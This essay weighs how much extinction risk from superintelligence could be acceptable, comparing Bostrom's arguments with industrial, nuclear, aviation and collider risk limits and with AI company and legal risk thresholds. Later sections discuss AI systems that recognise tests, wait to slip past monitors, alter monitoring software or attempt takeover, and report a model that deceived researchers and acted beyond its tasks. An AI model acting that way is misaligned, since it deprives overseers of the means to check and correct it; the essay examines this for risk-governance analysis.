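Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk for years, was alarmed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that the paper leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's work helped persuade many people to care about them. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the wider analysis to future work. But Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom make a bold case for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström also worries that politicians or AI executives will take the conclusions literally.

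Bostrom has replied in online discussions of the paper that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a reasonable view of ethics, though not the whole truth, and so is worth working out separately. He conceded that people might well quote the paper in the way critics fear. He also argued that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their existing citizens than as if they counted everyone who might live over the next million years.

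That is probably true, but there are many positions between those two. One critic pointed out that a politician who learned that everyone had become infertile, but would otherwise live happily, would surely call it a catastrophe, whereas on a strict person-affecting view the end of humanity would not in itself be bad. The critic added that if earlier generations had followed such a view, they would have risked everything for even the slimmest chance of immortality, and we might not be here.

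Evidence on public opinion is mixed. In a 2019 survey, Schubert and colleagues found that people want to prevent extinction but mostly don't see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. More people saw it as uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

Even a little concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results a lot. One reader suggested changing the model so that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is in about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Giving up a tenth of their life expectancy means waiting about 20 years, when the risk is 6%. Many parents would surely make that fairly modest sacrifice for such a big reduction in the chance of extinction.

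Häggström also argues that people today may want humanity, or their country or culture, to continue after their death. Bostrom suggests that concern for others roughly cancels out, since grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake, but this covers only concern for people who are already alive.

### One death for everyone

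Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in either case. Jones mentions at the end of his paper that many people see extinction as worse, a view that would lower the break-even risks.

A critic of Bostrom's paper used this equivalence to illustrate the 97% figure, imagining an offer to kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this offer is equivalent to a launch with a 97% risk of extinction. Nearly everyone would find the offer monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the launch, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

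Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to develop isn't, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This is a reasonable defence of the distinction between killing and taking risks, but it doesn't explain why extinction should count for no more than the individual deaths.

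Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give an economic reason to treat extinction separately from individual death. People can partly protect what they care about against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. Their model also implies that people who expect extinction become more impatient, because the future they would be saving for may never come, and that this weakens their incentive to prevent it.

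### Speculative lifespans

Several readers thought Bostrom had picked the 1,400 years almost arbitrarily. One said that a million years would make an immediate launch the best option in nearly every case. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, where the break-even risk would rise to 99.996%. But the change hardly affects how long to wait, because with either figure nearly all of the value comes from living to see a successful launch.

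The model is much more sensitive to a smaller gain in lifespan. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the best delay before launch would be about 11 years rather than eight months, given an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year in reducing it. Jones and Bostrom also assume that everyone who survives shares the benefits, but the owners of the technology might keep them, or a badly controlled AI might leave people alive in conditions worse than death. Either possibility makes an early launch less attractive.

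Other critics asked how likely medicine is to greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom includes such a breakthrough as a variation, but his main results leave it out. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but agreed that faster progress would be a good reason to wait. A 30-year-old has perhaps half a century in which a breakthrough could come, much longer than an 85-year-old has.

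### Who gets to decide?

Häggström also objects that nobody has consented to the operation. He guesses that ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 95% or even 1%, and would think the question was crazy. He admits that requiring everybody on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, might be too much, but suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

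Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from another critic that the patient in the surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, but it still helps to work out the risks and benefits beforehand. He thinks people can do the same for AI regardless of who ought to decide, and he expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from ideal.

An analysis can inform a choice without making it, but launching superintelligence differs from operating on one patient, who can refuse. A single launch date would apply to all 8 billion people, though on Bostrom's own account they should want different ones. An 85-year-old with heart disease might rationally want to launch next year, while a healthy 20-year-old would do better to wait until the risk is much lower.

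## How much risk other dangerous industries accept

Chemical works and nuclear reactors pose a smaller version of this problem when they endanger neighbours who never agreed to the risk. Regulators can't get every neighbour's permission, so they limit the risk a company may impose.

### Three bands of risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the method that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses to sort risks into three bands. HSE said in 2025 that it had no intention of changing the document's principles.

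| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

In the middle band, people tolerate a risk in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity. "Reasonably practicable" is a cost-benefit test that favours safety, because the company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical sites, mentions a suggestion that a company should pay up to ten times the benefit when the risk is near the top of the band. HSE valued preventing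 one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the company might have to spend £10 million to prevent one. In the p × r × L test, this means multiplying the benefit by up to ten before comparing it with the cost.

HSE combines a fixed limit on risk with a weighing of costs and benefits. It argues that cost-benefit analysis alone sets no maximum for the risk a person may have to bear, and that limits alone can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases.

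Industries rarely come close to the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE has a separate limit for major industrial sites where one accident could kill 50 people or more. It considers the risk intolerable if the chance of such an accident is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit can be much stricter than the one for an individual member of the public, even though the individual limit is a lower probability, 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose 50,000 people live around a chemical works, and an accident would kill 50 of them, with the wind determining which 50. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 5,000 a year, the site is already at the limit for large accidents, but each resident's risk is 1 in 5 million a year, well inside the broadly acceptable band.

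This treatment is stricter partly because small risks to many people can add up to a large toll, and partly because average risks don't reflect how the public reacts to a railway disaster. HSE also gives extra weight to hazards that could harm future generations. The figure came from a political judgement by ministers that the risk from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements.

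It's less clear that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate ones. In 1980, a committee advising America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed giving deaths in a single accident slightly more weight, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). HSE's guide for chemical sites notes that later research questioned this kind of extra weighting, and tells inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths.

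The tolerable probability falls as the number of deaths rises. If 1 in 5,000 is the limit for 50 deaths, it is 1 in 50,000 for 500 deaths and about 1 in 800 billion for 8 billion. HSE did not intend the rule to cover extinction, and warns that it may not suit even dam failures.

### Reactors, aircraft and rockets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants an operating reactor's yearly chance of a large-scale core melt to be below 1 in 10,000, and its yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material to be below 1 in a million. The second figure is lower because the containment building should hold even if the core melts. The NRC uses these goals to judge regulations in general, not to decide on particular licences. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one.

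Aircraft designers have to make any catastrophic failure "extremely improbable". Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, says the European definition of this is a probability of around one in a billion or less per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the number to a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from faults in aircraft systems, which had been causing about four. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of the target rate, or one in a billion per hour.

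Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, an American rocket launch must not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury. The expected number of casualties among the whole public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. Workers at neighbouring launch operations may each face ten times that individual risk.

Astronauts accept far more. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, gives NASA's limit as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, and puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. (MIRI is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence.)

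| Danger | Limit or goal | Who bears the risk | Did they choose it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large radioactive release | 1 in a million per reactor per year | People living nearby | Mostly not |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each kind of failure | Mainly passengers and crew | Yes, but passengers can't inspect the aircraft |
| Rocket hitting the public | 1 in a million per launch for any one person | People near the flight path | No |
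| Loss of a spacecraft's crew | 1 in 270 per mission | Astronauts | Yes, knowing the danger |

The rows aren't directly comparable because their units differ. If aircraft just meet the overall target of one accident per 10 million flight hours, someone who flies 100 hours a year has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying that year because of a system failure. Still, the limits are generally looser for people who chose the risk. An extinction risk from AI falls on everyone, and almost nobody has chosen it.

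### From p(doom) to a yearly risk

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. To compare this with a yearly limit, suppose the risk is the same every year and call it q. The chance of surviving ten years is (1 − q)¹⁰. If that is 90%, then

q = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05%

or about 1 in 95 a year. This is roughly 10,000 times one in a million.

The ratio uses one in a million, the level below which HSE usually asks for nothing more, but a risk can be well above that level and still be tolerable. The limit for risks imposed on the public is 1 in 10,000, and 1.05% is about 105 times that. A risk of 1.05% is also nearly three times NASA's limit for a mission, as if everybody on Earth had to fly almost three missions at that limit each year.

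Lower estimates lead to different answers. The table uses the medians from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament and Thorstad's 2021 estimate, and spreads each evenly over the years it covers.

| Estimate | Risk per year | Multiple of 1 in a million | HSE's band for the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, 10% in a decade | 1 in 95 | 10,500 | Unacceptable |
| Tournament AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 390 | Unacceptable |
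| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 49 | Tolerable if reduced as far as practicable |
| Thorstad, 0.00002% by 2070 | 1 in 245 million | 0.004 | Broadly acceptable |

These bands cover only the risk to each individual. If the rule for large accidents extended to 8 billion deaths, even Thorstad's figure would be more than 3,000 times too high.

The conversion to an annual risk also depends on the period chosen. The danger may be concentrated in the year or two when somebody first builds superintelligence. If building it carries a 10% risk and the danger then ends, averaging that risk over a century gives about 1 in 950 a year, which makes it look ten times smaller than averaging it over a decade does. The rule for rockets avoids this problem by limiting the risk of each launch. By that standard, a 10% risk from one launch of superintelligence would be 100,000 times the limit for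 a member of the public.

### The collider and the end of the world

Regulators wrote all these limits for accidents that leave most people alive. Physicists had to consider a worse outcome around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start a new particle collider. Some people feared that it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

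Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One group relied mainly on the Moon having survived such collisions for 4.5 billion years. The other used the observed rate of exploding stars and concluded that the risk over the collider's planned ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, which it called a safe upper bound.

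In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Kent questioned whether a bound of 1 in 50 million was low enough. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of that size means 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that the collider would never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, so the bound alone shouldn't reassure anyone. The first group had even said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the claim after Kent criticized it.

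These figures were upper limits on the risk, based on evidence from nature. The actual risk may well have been zero.

Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with British policy on nuclear waste, which accepted at most a 1 in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Killing everyone is roughly a billion times worse, so the matching limit is about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Including 10¹⁷ future lives lowers it to about 1 in 10²².

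It is hard to show that a new experiment meets such a limit, because the safety argument might contain a mistake. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the task is to rule out a global catastrophe. But he thought more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have greatly lowered the bounds on the collider's risk before the full programme began.

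Some people involved in the decisions at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed a looser standard. Under it, an artificial extinction risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent wasn't persuaded, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

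An even looser limit comes from the Second World War. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suspected that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". A 10% chance is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

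A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, compared with 120 for the collider. The physicists were also trying to rule out a danger they didn't believe in, whereas Hubinger believes the danger from AI is real.

Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before any such experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in it. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety similarly requires launch limits to be published before use. A laboratory that chooses a limit after doing its safety analysis can too easily fit the limit to the result.

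### Does the comparison hold?

The aircraft limit started from a count of accidents, and no such count exists for superintelligence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work, so they can't calculate failure rates from the design either. Dividing a 10% p(doom) by an engineering limit therefore gives a ratio that looks more exact than it is.

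But regulators usually treat missing data as a reason to be stricter. HSE may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and control it accordingly. Until 1975, American regulators had no way to calculate a reactor's overall risk and relied instead on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probability limits with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees.

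A limit for one site also differs from a limit for a whole industry, as MIRI's engineer acknowledges. If ten companies contributed equally to a yearly risk of 1%, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000, still ten times HSE's limit for the public.

The limits also came late. American power reactors had been running for almost 30 years when the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Behrens and Özcan give the similar example of American dams, for which the government introduced safety rules in 1978 after several major failures. A young technology can reasonably be allowed more accidents than modern aviation if people can recover from them, but its youth doesn't justify a higher risk of extinction. Early air crashes killed one planeload at a time, and engineers could study the wreckage and improve the next design, whereas nobody would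 be left to learn from human extinction.

The benefits of AI could be far larger than those of a chemical works. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. If AI halved that, as in Jones's example, each person's annual risk would fall by half a percentage point, which would offset a decade of 1% annual extinction risk in about 20 years. This is a serious objection to applying HSE's limits mechanically. The limits exist partly to stop some people from bearing too much risk for the benefit of others, and that concern matters less if everyone shares both the risk and the benefit. But Häggström's objection about consent still stands, because astronauts who accept high risks for large benefits make that choice for themselves.

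Restricting a dangerous technology can also cause deaths. The committee that advises the NRC estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths. A nuclear rule so strict that it led to more coal plants could have led to more deaths. Stopping an AI project can also be dangerous, so a limit should be compared with the risk that stopping would remove (p × r) rather than with p(doom) itself.

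The comparison doesn't need to be precise for anyone who believes the 10% estimate, because a risk 100 times lower would still be at HSE's limit for the public. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate can consistently call the risk tolerable, but a company still has to keep reducing a risk in the tolerable band. Under HSE's guide for chemical sites, each operator has to answer two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

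## Limits written for AI by companies and governments

HSE's limits have two parts, a harm and the highest yearly probability of that harm that a company may impose. A limit on AI risk could take the same form:

P(harm ≥ S) ≤ p₀ over a period T

where:

- P is the probability;
- S is the size of the harm, such as a number of deaths;
- p₀ is the highest probability allowed;
- T is the period, such as a year.

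This is called a risk threshold. For extinction, S would be everyone alive, and p₀ might be one in 100,000 a year.

Some dangers exist without AI. Terrorists might build a biological weapon with or without a chatbot's help, so it makes little sense to hold an AI company responsible for the whole risk. A marginal limit covers only what one system adds:

P(harm ≥ S with the system) − P(harm ≥ S without it) ≤ m

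where m is the largest increase allowed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, usually prefer this version when AI worsens an existing danger, but not when it creates a new one, such as a system escaping human control. They want the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

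A marginal limit caps the risk a model adds compared with a world without it. That could mean a world with no AI, with rivals' current models, or with the company's previous model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that companies choose different baselines and warn that the total risk can rise unnoticed. Suppose ten companies each release five models in a year, and each model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk compared with the models already on the market. Every model stays within a marginal limit of 1 in 100,000, but the 50 models together raise the yearly risk by 1 in 2,000.

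How strict a limit is also depends on the period and the range of risks it covers. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a biological weapon that takes three years to develop. A company that applied a limit of 1 in 100,000 separately to ten different routes to extinction could accept a total risk of about 1 in 10,000.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are stated abilities that trigger safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers can test for an ability much more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the risk depends on more than ability.

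Suppose 100 people a year would try to start a pandemic with a model's help, and the model raises each one's chance of success by one in a million. The model then adds about 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a deliberate pandemic. If identity checks keep out 95 of the 100, the model adds only 1 in 200,000. Under a marginal limit of 1 in 100,000, the company could release the same model with the checks but not without them.

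Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they apply directly to the harm. Risk thresholds also let a company use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. With capability thresholds alone, a company could accept ten times more risk in one area than another without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished and profitable, that whatever risk it carries is acceptable.

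The risk is hard to estimate. In the example, it depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much the model would help each of them. Companies know what their models can do, but intelligence agencies know more about potential attackers, and there are few past incidents to learn from.

A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and asking different assessors about each. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that attackers obtain a pathogen, and another the chance that they grow enough of it. This makes it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate, as long as the second assessor assumes that the first step succeeded.

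Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use both kinds of threshold, in this order:

1. Choose a limit on risk.
2. Work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, given the safeguards in place.
3. Make decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities.

In the example, the limit is 1 in 100,000 and there are 100 would-be attackers, so the model may raise each attacker's chance of success by at most 1 in 10 million. The company would then look for a test result that corresponds to that amount of help. Because the estimates are so rough, Koessler and colleagues don't want the risk threshold alone to decide the matter. Exceeding it might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to let outsiders run more tests.

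The advice to use capability thresholds seems good as long as companies first set a limit on risk. Without that limit, a company cannot tell whether its thresholds are too strict or too loose. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was.

Capability thresholds are also getting harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

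### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their systems would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a system would operate, so a company could keep the promise without giving a probability. Ziosi and colleagues report that capability thresholds are now the usual choice.

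The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI won't release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to a risk threshold. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It won't deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above "acceptable levels", but it gives no number for those levels.

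OpenAI's risk tiers describe what a model can do. In the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measure progress and cost rather than danger. For example, one threshold covers AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, or that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic recommends that any developer who reaches this threshold make a "strong argument" that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The policy doesn't specify whether that means 99% confidence or 99.999%, a difference that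 matters greatly when the catastrophe could be extinction.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. It now publishes regular reports in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

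This is closer to the p × r × L test than to HSE's top band, where ordinary benefits can't justify the risk. Anthropic also makes some firmer commitments that depend on its competitors. If it is confident that other relevant developers are following its recommendations for the whole industry, it aims to follow them too. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

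In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation used in training is an even rougher guide to a model's danger than its capabilities are, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

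Companies can show they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, a company has to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin. The margin allows for abilities the tests missed, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

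But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. It can express a risk as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". Ziosi and colleagues quote an example from the Code in which the probability is "unlikely" and the impact is "high". Both a 5% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance would fit that description.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, specifies harm more exactly, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for handling such risks and follow it. In the formula, the law sets S but not p₀. It also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction, which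 would kill about 150 million times as many.

| Text | Size of harm | Maximum probability | Who judges a model first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" | None | Each company |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | None | Each company, by its own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None | Each company |
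| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | None | Anthropic |

Neither the EU's rules nor California's set a maximum probability of extinction, and no binding rule anywhere appears to do so. A company that estimated a 1% risk of extinction from its next model might struggle to defend that risk as acceptable, but it would not have exceeded any numerical limit in the law.

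In 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to fill in some of the detail with *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it covers deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm as well as the more usual risks of weapons and cyberattacks, and it recommends a safety margin. Some of these harms don't show up in tests of what a model can do, so capability thresholds are a poor way to limit them. Ziosi and colleagues add that harms such as discrimination remain hard to express as a probability and a severity.

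### Testing a limit of one in 100,000

Suppose a regulator did require a company to show that its new system had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. That would be ten times stricter than HSE's limit for one member of the public.

The company can't show from experience alone that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe. Running a million copies of the system wouldn't shorten the wait, because copies with the same flaws on the same planet aren't independent tests.

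The company could instead break the risk into parts that it can test:

yearly risk = N × a × u × c

where:

- N is the number of tasks a year in which the system has enough access to start a disaster;
- a is the chance that it attempts something disastrous in one of these tasks;
- u is the chance that the monitors miss the attempt;
- c is the chance that a missed attempt ends in extinction.

If N is 10 million and both u and c are 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk is 10 × a. To meet the limit, a must be at most 1 in a million. The company could be 95% confident of that after 3 million tests with no attempts. It could show that the monitors miss at most 1 in 1,000 attempts by staging 3,000 and catching them all. Automated tests on that scale are feasible, so in theory the company can meet the limit.

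Each part of this calculation has a weakness. A system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, in which case 3 million clean results are little evidence of how it behaves in real work. Anthropic itself warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

The figure for u comes from attempts that the testers invented. A system that understood its monitors could wait until it expected to get past them. If the monitors missed half of its real attempts instead of 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk would be 1 in 200.

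No test can measure c, because nobody has seen an AI system seriously attempt a takeover, so nobody can count how often such attempts succeed. The company would have to ask experts, whose estimates of p(doom) already differ by factors of a hundred or more.

The whole argument could also be wrong. Suppose the company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked something and the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the company would have to be more than 99.9% sure of its reasoning. Kent raised the same problem about the particle collider, for which physicists had a far better theory.

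In other industries, companies often set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety.

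Numerical limits work better for smaller and more familiar harms. Criminals carry out cyberattacks all the time, so researchers can estimate how often attacks succeed without AI and then how much AI helps at each stage. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method of this kind that researchers have already applied to nine types of cyber risk. Researchers have no such record from which to estimate the risk of loss of control.

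A limit of 1 in 100,000 on extinction risk could still be useful, because it is much easier to show that a system exceeds the limit than that it meets it. If the system attempted sabotage in one of every 10,000 tests, the formula would give a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit. The system would still exceed the limit if the company had overestimated c by a factor of ten.

When tests find no sign of danger, whether a system is approved depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it can't rule out that the model has. A regulator that applied the same rule to a limit on extinction risk would probably reject every very powerful system, even a safe one. If the regulator had to prove that the risk was too high, it would have to approve any system that behaved well in tests.

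### Prohibitions alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues propose that AI regulation combine two approaches used in other dangerous industries. For the most severe events, developers would have to provide guarantees rather than probabilities. For other risks, developers would map the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. Independent experts could audit these estimates, and regulators would compare them with preset limits before certifying a system for release. Capability scores would be only one input to the estimates.

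A guarantee shows that a system can't do something under stated conditions, however likely anyone thinks it is. This is appealing for extinction risk because people wouldn't have to agree on p(doom) or measure c.

However, developers can't yet give such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI. Until that research succeeds, requiring developers to guarantee that their systems can't cause extinction would amount to banning the most capable systems. Such a rule would have much the same effect as the prohibition in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* and would face the same objections.

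Narrower prohibitions could work sooner. For example, a regulator might forbid companies from letting an AI system change the software that monitors it, and an inspector could check compliance by reviewing who and what has access to that software. But a list of forbidden steps covers only the routes to disaster that someone has already thought of.

### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its own limits to two versions of a model called Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the first version had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that this version had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a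 person guiding each step.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest threshold. OpenAI added stronger safeguards and still released the model that month.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework* after Astra came close to the Critical level. A revision can make rules stricter, and OpenAI did accept a computing overhead of about 20% for its new monitoring. But a limit offers less protection if the company can rewrite it when a model is about to reach it.

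The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not come out at all. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had failed to follow instructions during internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

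These problems concern how the model behaved rather than what it could do. OpenAI thought safeguards could contain the danger from GPT-6 Astra, which had a more alarming label, but it evidently did not trust GPT-6.1 Astra enough to release it.

The decision is good evidence that a company's own limit can constrain it. OpenAI gave up an October launch of a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short.

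But OpenAI had set the bar, run the tests and judged the results. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" how much risk the company saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, or how much it would have accepted. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. If a rival had been about to overtake OpenAI, the same leaders could have decided differently, and outsiders would have had no agreed numerical limit on risk to hold them to.

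At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems make the danger unavoidable, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. This is a sensible safeguard, because every company in a race can make that argument.

Outside assessors are gaining some access to AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Assessors can catch a company that misreads its own evidence, but they can't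 judge a risk too high unless somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

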